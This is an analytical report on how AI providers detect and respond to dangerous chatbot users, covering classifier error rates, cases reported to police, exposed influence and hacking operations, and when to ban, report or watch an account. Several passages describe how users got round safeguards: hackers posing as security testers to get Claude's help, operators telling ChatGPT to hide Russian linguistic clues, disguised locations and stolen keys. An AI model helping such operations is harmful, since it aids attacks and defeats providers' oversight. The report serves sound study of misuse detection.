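The argument became political after the attacks of September 2001, when the US Defense Department began Total Information Awareness, a research programme to find terrorists by searching for patterns in large collections of records. Congress ended its funding in 2003. The security writer Bruce Schneier made the best-known calculation in a 2006 article for Wired. He assumed that a system with a 1% false-positive rate searched a trillion events a year, such as phone calls and purchases, for ten real plots. The police would then have to investigate 27 million potential plots every day. Jeff Jonas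 and Jim Harper added in a Cato Institute paper the same year that credit-card companies can learn from a huge number of past frauds, but terrorist attacks are too few and too varied to show a reliable pattern.

The computer scientists David Jensen, Matthew Rattigan and Hannah Blau had argued in 2003 that such critiques assumed an unrealistically simple system. Their simulations showed that accuracy could improve substantially if a system worked in stages and used the connections between people. However, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2008 that automatically identifying terrorists by data mining was neither feasible nor desirable.

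Chatbot conversations are more useful for detection than the records in that debate, because a user may state a purpose that a phone bill would not show. A detector can therefore have a higher ratio of sensitivity to false positives. Jonas and Harper's point about the shortage of examples still applies, because providers have few conversations from real mass-casualty attackers to train a classifier on.

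### Error rates of real classifiers

Companies have published some error rates for detectors of dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first generation of weapons classifiers, which Cunningham and colleagues later improved. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested detectors of hacking requests. The table gives the figures for the probe they selected for further experiments.

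| Detector | Material tested | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | General chemistry questions | 1.5% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Graduate-level chemistry questions | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during one month | 0.05% |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | 6.7% |

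The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the classifier flagged, including any dangerous ones, but it must be close to the false-positive rate because nearly all queries are harmless. The 2025 system flagged 0.38% of real traffic. In the newer system, a probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a second check, which flags roughly one in 110 of those. That rate is close to the 1% in the invented example, but the first stage there sent on only 0.1%.

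False flags fall mostly on people who work near dangerous subjects. An average across all users can hide this, as it does for Anthropic's Fable 5 model, released in June 2026. When the model's safeguards trigger, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that this happens in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the false flags (The Hacker News, 2026). But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on a graduate-level science test drops from 93% to 56% if its refusals count as failures, so the safeguards must have blocked about 40% of the questions.

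The detectors also miss many attacks. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe missed 9% of plainly worded hacking requests, 26% of conversations that became malicious gradually, and 42% of requests that another AI model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more expensive detector, missed 16%, 21% and 34% of these. A company can miss fewer attacks by flagging more readily, but it then gets more false alarms. When Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's protection against hacking, it said the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. Kramár and colleagues instead gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when setting the threshold, because attacks are so rare.

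A small test can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. In 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. It caught 94.8% of the dangerous test prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used just over 300 prompts, and the published accuracy figures imply only about 80 of them were harmless. A detector with a false-positive rate of nearly 4% could have flagged none of those 80 by chance.

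In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, which had suddenly made nuclear weapons a common topic. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. This is a good example of a later stage that uses different evidence, though Anthropic gives no error rate for it.

Even the definition of a flag can change the result. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a detector that can allow a request, deny it or refer it to a person. Counting referrals as flags gives a false-positive rate of 11.7% and a sensitivity of 95%. Counting only denials gives a false-positive rate of 1.5% and a sensitivity of 0.8%. The detector referred 68.5% of the test traffic to people, a share that can't be worked out from either pair of rates alone. Much of that traffic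 was attacks, so the share would be lower in ordinary use, but a provider would still need to know it before hiring reviewers.

These figures all concern weapons science, hacking or attacks on AI agents. They don't measure how well a detector recognizes somebody planning to shoot people, where the evidence more often lies in the person's mood and intentions than in technical content.

### A classifier with high precision

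OpenAI has published useful figures for a different problem, detecting sexual images of children. It released a classifier for these images on November 16, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). The classifier looks for signs of abuse in images that are not yet in any database. Business Standard reports that OpenAI estimates the classifier would cut the number of images for review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as the existing system.

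A flag from the new classifier is therefore about twice as likely to be correct. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* adds that human reviewers confirmed 72% of its flags on real images as previously unknown abuse material. If the two results are comparable, the old system's precision was about 37%. Of every 1,000 images it flagged, around 625 would have been harmless. The new classifier would flag 520 images instead, about 145 of them harmless, cutting false flags by more than three quarters.

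This is an improvement, but 72% precision is not a realistic target for detecting attack plans. Abuse images are far more common than attack plans, and the images themselves are illegal, so a reviewer doesn't have to guess what the user intends.

### What false flags cost

Reviewing a million false flags takes perhaps less labour than you might expect. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 people. A large company could afford that once a year, but if the detector produced a million false flags every week, the company would need about 2,500 reviewers. The review budget therefore depends more on the total number of flags than on the detector's precision.

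Precision matters more for the quality of the reviewers' work. Each of those 50 reviewers would read about 20,000 cases a year and see two dangerous users. People struggle to stay alert for something so rare, so the 90% sensitivity in the invented example is probably optimistic for a tired reviewer.

Mistaken bans also harm users. Novelists and historians write about violence, and researchers ask about pathogens or security flaws. OpenAI notes that people also bring fear and anger about violent events to ChatGPT. If they are banned by mistake, they lose their conversations and perhaps a tool they need for work. OpenAI allows appeals, but users can appeal only after the ban. If only 1% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 were wrong, 114,000 accounts were banned by mistake.

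A mistaken report to the police is worse. In 2013, detectives in Suffolk County, New York, visited a family's home after a former employer reported searches on a work computer for "pressure cooker bombs" and "backpacks". They found nothing criminal. In 2022, The New York Times described the case of a San Francisco father who had photographed his small son's groin for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the pictures as abuse, and the company closed his account. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account.

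An unexpected visit from armed officers can endanger a person in distress. Someone who fears such a visit may also stop talking about violent thoughts, including to people who could help. Nobody has published a count of innocent chatbot users whom the police have visited, so an assessor can't reliably quantify these harms.

Publicity and lawsuits over harm also push AI providers towards flagging more people, because a missed attacker makes the news and most false flags do not. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI over harm to users and others. The Indian Express reports that they allege ChatGPT helped people plan mass shootings.

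### Why nobody can count the missed cases

A provider can't measure sensitivity directly, because it can count the dangerous users it flagged but not the ones it missed.

Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations doesn't solve this. Suppose the detector on the invented service caught only 50 of the 100 dangerous users. A reviewer who examined a million unflagged users at random would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the other 50. If the reviewer found none, the provider would learn almost nothing about whether the detector's sensitivity was 50% or 99%.

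Two detectors can provide an estimate of the number of dangerous users if they err independently. If one finds 60 dangerous users, another finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists, the second has found two thirds of the first one's cases. Its 50 cases would then be about two thirds of the total, which puts the total at about 75. But a careful attacker who looks harmless to one detector will probably look harmless to the other, and the method then underestimates the total.

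Providers can also pay people to behave like attackers. Anthropic's nuclear classifier caught some of the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is a better test than one with prepared prompts, but the testers made deliberately alarming requests, and a real attacker has reason to be less obvious.

Average sensitivity is also the wrong figure for *d*, the chance that the provider stops an attacker who would otherwise have escaped. Suppose 80 of the 100 dangerous users are careless and the detector flags 95% of them, while the other 20 are careful and it flags 20% of them. Its overall sensitivity is 80%. But many of the careless users would not have escaped anyway, so *d* depends heavily on the 20% rate for careful users.

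### When low precision is tolerable

Monitoring for rare attackers can be useful despite the low base rate, though some critics conclude otherwise. Schneier's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the police investigate every alarm, and a provider can take a much smaller step first.

If acting on a dangerous user brings a benefit *B* and acting on a harmless one does harm *C*, a step is worthwhile when precision × *B* is larger than (1 − precision) × *C*. At a precision of 0.01%, the benefit has to be about 10,000 times the harm. A second automated check can easily meet this condition because it does very little harm to a harmless user, who may never notice it, but sending the police to a million homes to find 99 dangerous people could not. After the third stage, precision is 45%, so the benefit of a police visit only has to be 1.25 times the harm, which is plausible if the visit might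 prevent a massacre.

Companies already use this reasoning. Anthropic explains that the first stage of its weapons detector can produce more false positives because it passes a suspicious exchange to a better classifier instead of refusing it. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched the model, despite the many false positives, because misuse could be catastrophic. Harmless users whose questions were blocked were switched to a weaker model. An update in August reduced these switches by about 85% in testing. Anthropic says that users who turn off automatic switching can rewrite a blocked message and try again. OpenAI first responds to a user who seems to be seeking sexual images of children with a warning and a 24-hour pause. After repeated violations, it may close the account and report the user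 to the police.

A small, reversible inconvenience can become a large one if it keeps happening to the same person. After the August update, Fable 5 still sent professional virology, toxicology and drug-development questions to the weaker model, which amounts to a lasting loss of access for researchers in those fields.

Low-effort screening steps also do little to stop an attack by themselves. A first flag with a precision of 0.01% helps interdiction only by selecting cases for closer review, and that benefit is lost if nobody reviews them or if the next stage merely repeats the first one's mistakes.

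## Checking the estimate against known cases

Enough cases are now public for a rough check on *d*, the chance that a provider stops an attacker who would otherwise have escaped. In some, police reached a chatbot user before the user hurt anyone. In others, a provider uncovered an operation already under way, or investigators read the chats only after an attack. A case from the first group counts towards *d* only if the user would have attacked and nobody else would have stopped them, which is usually the hardest part to establish.

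### Threats reported to the police

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida, began discussing his ex-girlfriend with ChatGPT in March 2026, after she ended their six-month relationship. IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*, which draws on court records, reports that he wrote he would kill her "by the end of this month" and later threatened her family as well. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. According to NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*, the FBI gave two months of Zhou's chats to the county sheriff, six days before Zhou was arrested in May. On August 13 he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a phone, and a judge sentenced him to eight years' probation.

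The sheriff's office acted quickly once it had the chats, but the earlier steps look slow. If Zhou set his deadline in March, it had passed weeks before the sheriff's office heard of it. Neither report gives the date OpenAI contacted the FBI, so the delay could have been at OpenAI, the FBI or both.

It is uncertain whether Zhou would have killed his ex-girlfriend. A deputy who read his messages saw "rehearsal and planning" in them. Zhou's lawyer said Zhou had been going through a mental-health episode and owned no guns, although Zhou had told ChatGPT that he did. He had also sent his ex-girlfriend threatening messages, and she had screenshots, so she might have stopped him without OpenAI's help. But neither report mentions a complaint from her before deputies came to check on her. Of the public cases, this is the best candidate for a killing that a provider helped to prevent.

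At least three times between August and November 2026, Anthropic told the authorities about threats that users had typed to Claude. The dates come from Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026), which relays local news reports, and from *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, for which Tom's Hardware checked the Florida court's records.

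| User | Target of the threat | Date of message | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in San Francisco | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | August 14 | Anthropic told the police four days later; no arrest or charge by September 4 |
| Woman in Florida | A county sheriff's office | September 26 | Felony charge on September 30 |
| Man in South Korea | Anthropic's headquarters | November 24 | Police searched his home on December 2 and found no explosives |

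The South Korean man was almost certainly not planning an attack. He told the police that he had been swearing at Claude as a joke because he disliked its answers, and they closed the matter on the spot, though they are still considering whether a threat made only to a chatbot can be a crime. The case is more useful as a test of whether the police can find an overseas user. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reports that Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately and that Korean investigators traced the man through his internet address. Most of the eight days therefore passed after Anthropic had contacted the FBI.

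The other two are harder to judge. The man in San Francisco wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei in his sights. Anthropic banned his account, but nothing public shows how serious he was. The woman in Florida allegedly wrote that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and mentioned a new gun the next day. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that software flagged the conversation, an employee judged the threat credible and the company informed the police. The Polish news report *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem* (RMF24) says she denied intending an attack.

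Two of these three threats were against Anthropic. Any company has a strong reason to investigate threats to its own staff, and Freedom Bunker quotes Anthropic as saying it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". A threat against a stranger may not get the same attention, although the Florida case shows that it sometimes does.

A fourth case may not have started with a referral. In August 2026, police in San Antonio, Texas, arrested a 22-year-old man accused of discussing an attack on an elementary school with an Anthropic chatbot. The FBI had alerted the police, but Texas Public Radio's *As generative AI grows, so do concerns about criminal misuse* (2026) says it is unclear how the FBI first learned of the threats.

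Zhou and the three users in the table all named their target to the chatbot. Recognizing such threats is the easiest task a provider faces, though deciding whether the user means them is harder. These cases therefore provide some evidence about *d* for impulsive lone individuals, but very little for people who are trying to stay hidden.

### Operations exposed while they were running

Organizations have revealed more to chatbots than most individuals do. ChatGPT refused to help the user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The user later had it edit status reports on a much larger programme, called "cyber special operations" in the reports. One report said that 300 people in the user's province were working on it, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere in China. OpenAI counted more than 100 tactics in the user's messages,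 from flooding critics' posts with hostile comments to impersonating American immigration officials.

OpenAI could confirm some of the user's claims from public sources. The Takaichi report named a hashtag, and investigators found it on several platforms from late October 2025. Another message described a fake obituary for a living dissident, which matched posts from August 2023. OpenAI could not confirm many others, including what the user wrote about using local models, and someone reporting to superiors has a reason to exaggerate.

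OpenAI learned of the anti-Takaichi campaign because an official used ChatGPT for help with the wording of a report. None of the posts OpenAI found appeared to come from ChatGPT, so the company would have missed the campaign if it had looked only for people using its model to produce propaganda.

The exposure came late, as the obituary shows that the programme was at least two years old when OpenAI was checking the Takaichi accounts in late November 2025. Others had also seen parts of it. In 2023, Meta linked a related network of fake accounts to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and by the user's own count, social-media platforms removed almost 200 of the Takaichi campaign's accounts within days. The chats added an inside view of the staffing and methods, and a link between campaigns that outsiders might have treated as separate.

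They probably did not prevent much harm. Of more than 50,000 posts that the user's unit recorded on Western platforms, fewer than 150 got more than 300 shares or comments. The harassment of individual dissidents was more serious, but banning one account won't end a programme with hundreds of staff and its own models.

The operators of one Russian campaign asked the model directly for help with concealment. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with an Israeli address and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The operators disguised their location, wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. The model may well have helped them fool the people who read their posts, but OpenAI could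 see from the instruction exactly what they were trying to hide.

A sceptical reader could have found out that the institute was dubious without seeing the chats. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Another article referred to a German government by what looks like a literal translation of a Slavic phrase, which might have pointed to a Slavic-speaking writer. The prompts gave OpenAI much better evidence that the people promoting the institute were in Russia. OpenAI could not work out how they were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute.

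The institute's website dates from February 2025, about 18 months before OpenAI published its findings in August 2026. As far as OpenAI knows, nobody had reported the campaign before then. Most of its posts reached few people, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

The French-speaking criminal whose careless mistakes cast doubt on the value of good advice used the alias frkoo, among others. Anthropic describes how well frkoo and their associates hid as "mixed", which seems generous. Frkoo's system searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and other credentials, which enabled most of the confirmed break-ins that Anthropic links to them. They also uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's systems.

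The group disguised its access to AI for roughly three weeks by using a victim's stolen key, either because it was being more careful or perhaps just to save money. Frkoo used this access to keep building a shop for stolen payment-card data. This weakened the disguise, because anyone who could read the traffic could compare the shop under construction with the one already online.

Anthropic doesn't say which clue it noticed first, so it is hard to know how much the chats mattered. The victims of extortion would have learned of the thefts anyway, and any competent investigator might have found frkoo's exposed server. The chats did let Anthropic connect the break-ins, when each victim would have seen only its own. But three weeks is a long time for a group that could take over a company's cloud systems in an afternoon, and much of the stolen data was already gone.

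More skilled intruders have been exposed too. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) reports that Anthropic began to suspect a state-sponsored Chinese group in September 2025 and spent ten days mapping its activity, banning accounts as it found them. The hackers had tried to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded with a small number. The discovery came too late for those few but may have protected some of the others.

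At the peak, this group's AI agents made thousands of requests, often several per second. No human team could work that fast or would leave such a conspicuous record with an outside company. We don't know whether the speed led to the group's detection. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that automated its evasion of security software, also risked exposure by delegating so much work to a hosted model.

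### Chats that investigators read afterwards

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army master sergeant, killed himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and where to get supplies on his way there. According to SFist's *ChatGPT Has Now Been Used In Two High-Profile, Violent Attacks* (2026), nobody at OpenAI checked for his conversations until after the explosion.

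The chats did nothing to stop him, and he could not be prosecuted. They weren't needed to explain his motives either, since he had left notes. SFist suggests that OpenAI may have started flagging such questions internally because of this case. If so, the case is a poor guide to what the company would notice today.

The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and injured six, left a much longer record. The accused student, who has pleaded not guilty, had sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages in the previous year, or about 18 a day. A reporter read them all for Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) and found dozens of conversations that revealed loneliness, grievance, suicidal thoughts and a preoccupation with extremist violence. ChatGPT suggested crisis hotlines. NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into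 ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it contacted the police about the account after the shooting.

On the morning of the attack, the student spent nearly three hours asking about firearms and mass shootings. His last question came about three minutes before the first shots. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic took four days to tell the police, and in Florida, the charge came four days after the woman's message. At anything like that pace, no one could have acted on what the student wrote that morning in time to stop him.

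The earlier messages left plenty of time to act, but they were much less specific. A great many people tell chatbots that they are lonely or suicidal, and some of them also read about massacres, so the messages would have been harder to recognize as a warning without knowing what he went on to do. Putting the account on a watch list would have been a more realistic response to them than a police visit, and a reviewer could then have seen the final morning's questions within minutes. Even then, the police would have had to find him on a large campus in less than three hours.

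Questions about concealment have also appeared in court filings. Washington Examiner's *Florida adds ChatGPT to USF murder investigation* reports that, after two University of South Florida students were killed in April 2026, prosecutors alleged that the suspect had asked ChatGPT whether a car could be tracked by its identification number. Daily Citizen's *Florida Expands Criminal Investigation into ChatGPT*, published by the advocacy group Focus on the Family, reports that on the day prosecutors say he disposed of one victim's body, he asked whether a state park kept track of visitors' cars. Two days later, he asked whether Apple would know that a phone had a new user.

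These later questions came after at least one of the killings, so noticing them could not have prevented it. They may still have helped the prosecution, because someone who asks which traces he has left shows investigators where to look.

Prosecutors have used chat logs in other killings. In March 2026, they presented dozens of messages between a former professional American football player and ChatGPT while outlining their case over his girlfriend's death in Tennessee, the San Mateo Daily Journal reports. Cases like these are evidence that people reveal a lot to chatbots before and after violence. A case counts as a miss for *d* if the user revealed the plan beforehand, and it doesn't count at all if the revealing messages came only after the violence.

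### What people and organizations reveal

The Florida woman told deputies that she had used Claude as a diary. If many people treat chatbots this way, providers may learn of plans that relatives and friends never hear about. Most of the lone attackers in Schuurman and colleagues' sample did not tell anyone who they meant to kill. Some of them might have told a chatbot, because it is available at any hour and won't alert their family.

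But people who confide in a chatbot may also alert others, as Zhou did by threatening his ex-girlfriend directly. The student in Florida may have alerted nobody else, but his messages don't show what he told people offline. The most useful figure would be the share of attackers who confided only in a chatbot.

Organizations reveal themselves for a more ordinary reason: they depend on paperwork. The Chinese official had to write status reports, as did the workers at the Chinese technology company. According to OpenAI, the workers' edited reports included plans for backup accounts in case a platform closed the main ones. The Cambodian romance-scam network had ChatGPT generate daily reports estimating how much money it could still extract from each victim. It also used the model to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers.

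An employee who would never ask a chatbot to plan a crime may see no danger in asking it to tidy up a memo. To prevent this, an organization would have to make all its staff avoid hosted models even for routine work, which gets harder as the organization grows. When estimating *d* for a group, an assessor should therefore consider its translators and accountants as well as the people who plan the attacks.

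Attackers who are skilled at one kind of concealment may not be skilled at another. OpenAI's February 2026 report also describes a small set of accounts whose users posed as employees of a Hong Kong consultancy and drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts. They wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified characters normally used in mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours. Their cover story was meant for the emails' recipients, and they seem to have given much less thought to how they would look to OpenAI.

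Still, their precautions had some value. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Russia, but these users got access by disguising their location, as did the operators of the Russian campaign and of both campaigns in the June report. OpenAI found them later because of what they used ChatGPT to do. An equally careful user with a less revealing task might have gone unnoticed.

### The cases that never become public

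Published cases probably exaggerate how much the average attacker discloses, because providers choose which investigations to publish. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. A case is also easier to write up when the attacker has revealed a lot. Someone who asked a few dull questions over several months would make a poor case study even if the company caught them.

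Companies also have reasons not to disclose what they find. According to SFist's article on the Las Vegas and Canadian attacks, Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, says the company has been reluctant to disclose too many disturbing findings because they draw attention to its product's part in the threat. Marple now runs a nonprofit that studies AI risk, so he is hardly neutral, but the incentive he describes is real. Failures tend to come out through journalists, lawsuits and criminal trials rather than company disclosures.

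Successful referrals can remain hidden too. The public knows about the San Francisco threat because a newspaper obtained a police report. If officers visit someone, find no immediate danger and arrange psychiatric help, there may be no news story, and nobody can tell whether they prevented an attack. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's published figures on government requests leave out the reports it makes on its own initiative. Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that high-risk cases involving chatbots were increasing out of public view (*The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence*, 2026). In some of those cases, somebody may have stopped an attack.

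The worst gap in the known cases is the attackers whom no provider noticed. Ignoring them leads to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that made it into the sample. Suppose providers publish three cases of highly skilled groups in a year. There were five such groups if providers notice 60% of them, but 300 if they notice 1%. The three reports would look the same either way, and a reader might conclude from them that even skilled attackers get caught.

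The known cases leave *d* very uncertain, even for lone attackers. Providers reported four identifiable users to the authorities: Zhou and the three in the table. The Las Vegas explosion, the Florida State shooting and the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, were not prevented. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker but had not reported them. If all four reported users would have attacked, providers helped to stop four of seven attacks, or 57%. If only Zhou would have, the figure is one of four, or 25%, and if none would have, it is zero. Mother Jones lists further attacks in Finland and the United States, which would lower the first two figures, while unpublished referrals could raise all three.

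I would not use any of these percentages as an estimate of *d*. The cases are better evidence about particular steps, such as how long a referral takes or what kind of task exposes a group. They also go out of date, because after enough headlines about users whom Anthropic or OpenAI reported, some people will stop confiding in chatbots.

Tests with decoys could provide the missing denominator. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help planning such attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In a similar exercise, an independent body could open 100 accounts, have each behave like a different kind of attacker for several weeks, and count how many the provider's investigators decided to refer to the police. If they chose 14, the true rate for such accounts would probably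 be between 9% and 22%. The provider's reviewers could not know which accounts were decoys, so someone would have to intercept the reports before the police sent armed officers. The people playing attackers would also find it hard to imitate someone who has been confiding in a chatbot for a year.

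## Deciding whether to ban, report or observe

Suppose a reviewer has read a flagged conversation and thinks the user is probably planning an attack. If the company closes the account, the model stops helping him, but he learns that somebody noticed, and the company can no longer watch him. If it leaves the account open, it may find out who he is and who is working with him, but the model may keep helping him in the meantime. The choice affects *d*, because noticing an attacker doesn't help if he can carry on.

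Intelligence services have long had this problem. In the Second World War, British codebreakers could often work out where Axis supply ships would be in the Mediterranean. Sinking a ship that nobody could have seen might have made the Germans suspect that the British were reading their messages. Before attacking, the British therefore often flew a reconnaissance plane within sight of the ships, so that the crews would think the plane had found them.

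Police have a similar problem with suspects. In 2006, British officers were watching a group in London prepare to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. American officials wanted early arrests, while the British wanted to wait for more evidence. An arrest in Pakistan forced the decision, and British police arrested the group that night. The plot failed, but the first jury could not agree on whether the men had meant to attack aircraft, and prosecutors needed a second trial to convict three of them of planning to do so.

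An AI company has more reason than the police to act early. If it leaves a suspect's account open, its model may help him, and the company can't monitor him once he stops using the model. Detectives watching a bomb-maker usually aren't helping him, and they can arrest him if he sets off for the airport.

### Five possible responses

| Response | Does the user learn that someone noticed? | Can the provider learn more? | Does the model keep helping? |
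|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and warn | Yes | Yes, if he stays | Only with other requests |
| Ban | Yes | Only from stored records or a new account | No |
| Ban and report | Yes | The police can investigate | No |
| Restrict the model's help and watch | Perhaps | Yes | A little |
| Leave the account open | No | Yes | Yes |

Refusing a request and warning the user suits cases where the evidence is weak. A teenager who is showing off may stop, and a novelist loses only a few minutes, but a determined planner learns which wording to avoid. OpenAI has recently added a step between a warning and a ban. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. These measures harm a misjudged user less than a ban does,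 but a warning sign could be missed if the software ends the chats and no person reads them.

A ban works best when the model carries out much of the attack, as in a computer intrusion run by AI agents. It does much less against someone who already has a gun and mainly uses the chatbot to talk. He can open another account or switch to a local model that no provider can monitor.

Reporting him as well brings in people who can visit him, talk to his family and perhaps take the gun away. This is the natural response to an identifiable person who threatens someone's life, but it also does the most harm if the provider is wrong about him.

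The best-known precedent for restricting and watching comes from 1986, when the astronomer Clifford Stoll found an intruder in the computers of a laboratory in Berkeley, California. Stoll let the intruder stay and watched him for months, disrupting the connection when he came close to anything sensitive. He also planted a large set of fake military files, which kept the intruder online long enough for engineers to trace the line. The trail led to Hanover in West Germany, and to a group selling what it found to the KGB.

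A provider could do something similar by refusing the dangerous requests and answering the routine ones. Feeding the user false information, as Stoll did, would be riskier. Stoll knew that nobody had a legitimate reason to open those files, but a provider might be deceiving a chemist who needs the right answer to avoid an accident.

The case for leaving an account fully open is strongest when the user belongs to a network whose other members are unknown. In the Chinese "cyber special operations" case that OpenAI described, the user submitted the most revealing status reports after ChatGPT had refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. If OpenAI had banned the user immediately after the refusal, it would not have seen those reports. The account may have stayed open by luck rather than because OpenAI decided to watch it.

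Watching can also mean taking part in the harm. In 2015, the FBI seized Playpen, a website for sharing images of child abuse, and ran it from a government server for about two weeks to identify the visitors. The operation led to hundreds of arrests, but meanwhile people used the FBI's server to exchange pictures of abused children. The FBI had a warrant, though courts disagreed about whether it was valid, while a company would have to justify such a decision on its own authority.

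### When watching pays

Watching pays if the added chance of identifying the people involved, multiplied by the harm that identifying them would avert, is larger than the harm done in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance of identifying them if the provider acts now, and *q* the chance if it first watches for *t* days. If *H* is the harm at stake and *c* the harm done per day, the provider should watch when

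(*q* − *p*) × *H* > *c* × *t*

As an invented example, suppose that watching a user for ten days would raise the chance of identifying him from 30% to 60%, and that identifying him would prevent 100 units of harm. Watching would then prevent an expected 30 units. If he does 2 units of harm a day, he does 20 over the ten days, so watching is worthwhile. At 4 units a day he does 40, and the provider should ban him instead. The break-even point is 3 units a day.

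The daily harm of watching a hacker should include only what a ban would prevent. If he would be working on another service by the evening, a ban prevents very little, and watching him adds less harm than it seems to. The gain from watching should likewise include only what the provider can't get from records it already has. Investigators can still read his old conversations after he is banned.

The user may also leave before the provider learns more about who he is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he does so after five days. The expected gain from watching him falls from 30 to 15. At 2 units a day, the expected loss falls from 20 to 15, because half the time the watching ends early. The provider should then be indifferent between watching him and banning him, and should ban him if he is any more likely to leave.

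A worse possibility is that he attacks while the provider is still watching. If the chance of this is *x*, the probability that watching identifies him in time is 60% × (1 − *x*), compared with 30% for acting today. At 2 units of harm a day, watching is the better choice only if *x* is below one in six. Few people would leave a man with a rifle alone for ten days if there were a one-in-seven chance that he would use it, even though that is below the threshold. Part of the reason is that the provider doesn't know *x*, and its guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

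The opposite mistake is watching someone harmless. Suppose the chance that the user is dangerous is 45%, about the best precision in the earlier invented example. At 2 units a day, watching a dangerous user has a net benefit of 10 units, so the expected benefit is 4.5 units. Watching is worthwhile only if reading ten more days of an innocent person's conversations does less than about 8 units of harm (4.5 / 0.55). This calculation understates the benefit of watching in one respect, because another ten days may clear an innocent user whom the company would otherwise have banned or reported.

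Nobody can measure these units, so the rule won't settle an argument between an investigator and a privacy lawyer, but it does show what they should be arguing about. For a lone user with a personal account, the provider often has a name and payment details from the start. If *p* is already 90%, watching can add at most 10 units in this example, which five days at 2 units a day would cancel out. For an espionage group using false identities, *p* may be close to zero and the possible gain much larger. Watching therefore makes more sense for groups and state services than for impulsive individuals, provided the group isn't doing serious damage every day.

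### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI's stated practice gives investigators little opportunity to observe users. Once OpenAI decides that a user has committed an offence that merits a ban, it aims "to immediately revoke access". Investigators can still take time before making that decision, but the policy includes nothing about leaving an account open to learn more.

Anthropic says it may warn a user, suspend the account or close it. Its description of its threat investigators' work lists investigating and attributing an operation first, then banning the accounts, then sharing the findings. That order could mean the company observes an operation before banning the accounts, or it could just be a way of listing the team's jobs. In one cybercrime case in its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation (Anthropic, 2025).

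Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the best place to look for deliberate delay. It describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organizations. The group's operators posed as employees of legitimate security companies and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. The individual tasks looked innocent, but the sustained activity eventually exposed the operators. Anthropic then took ten days to map the operation.

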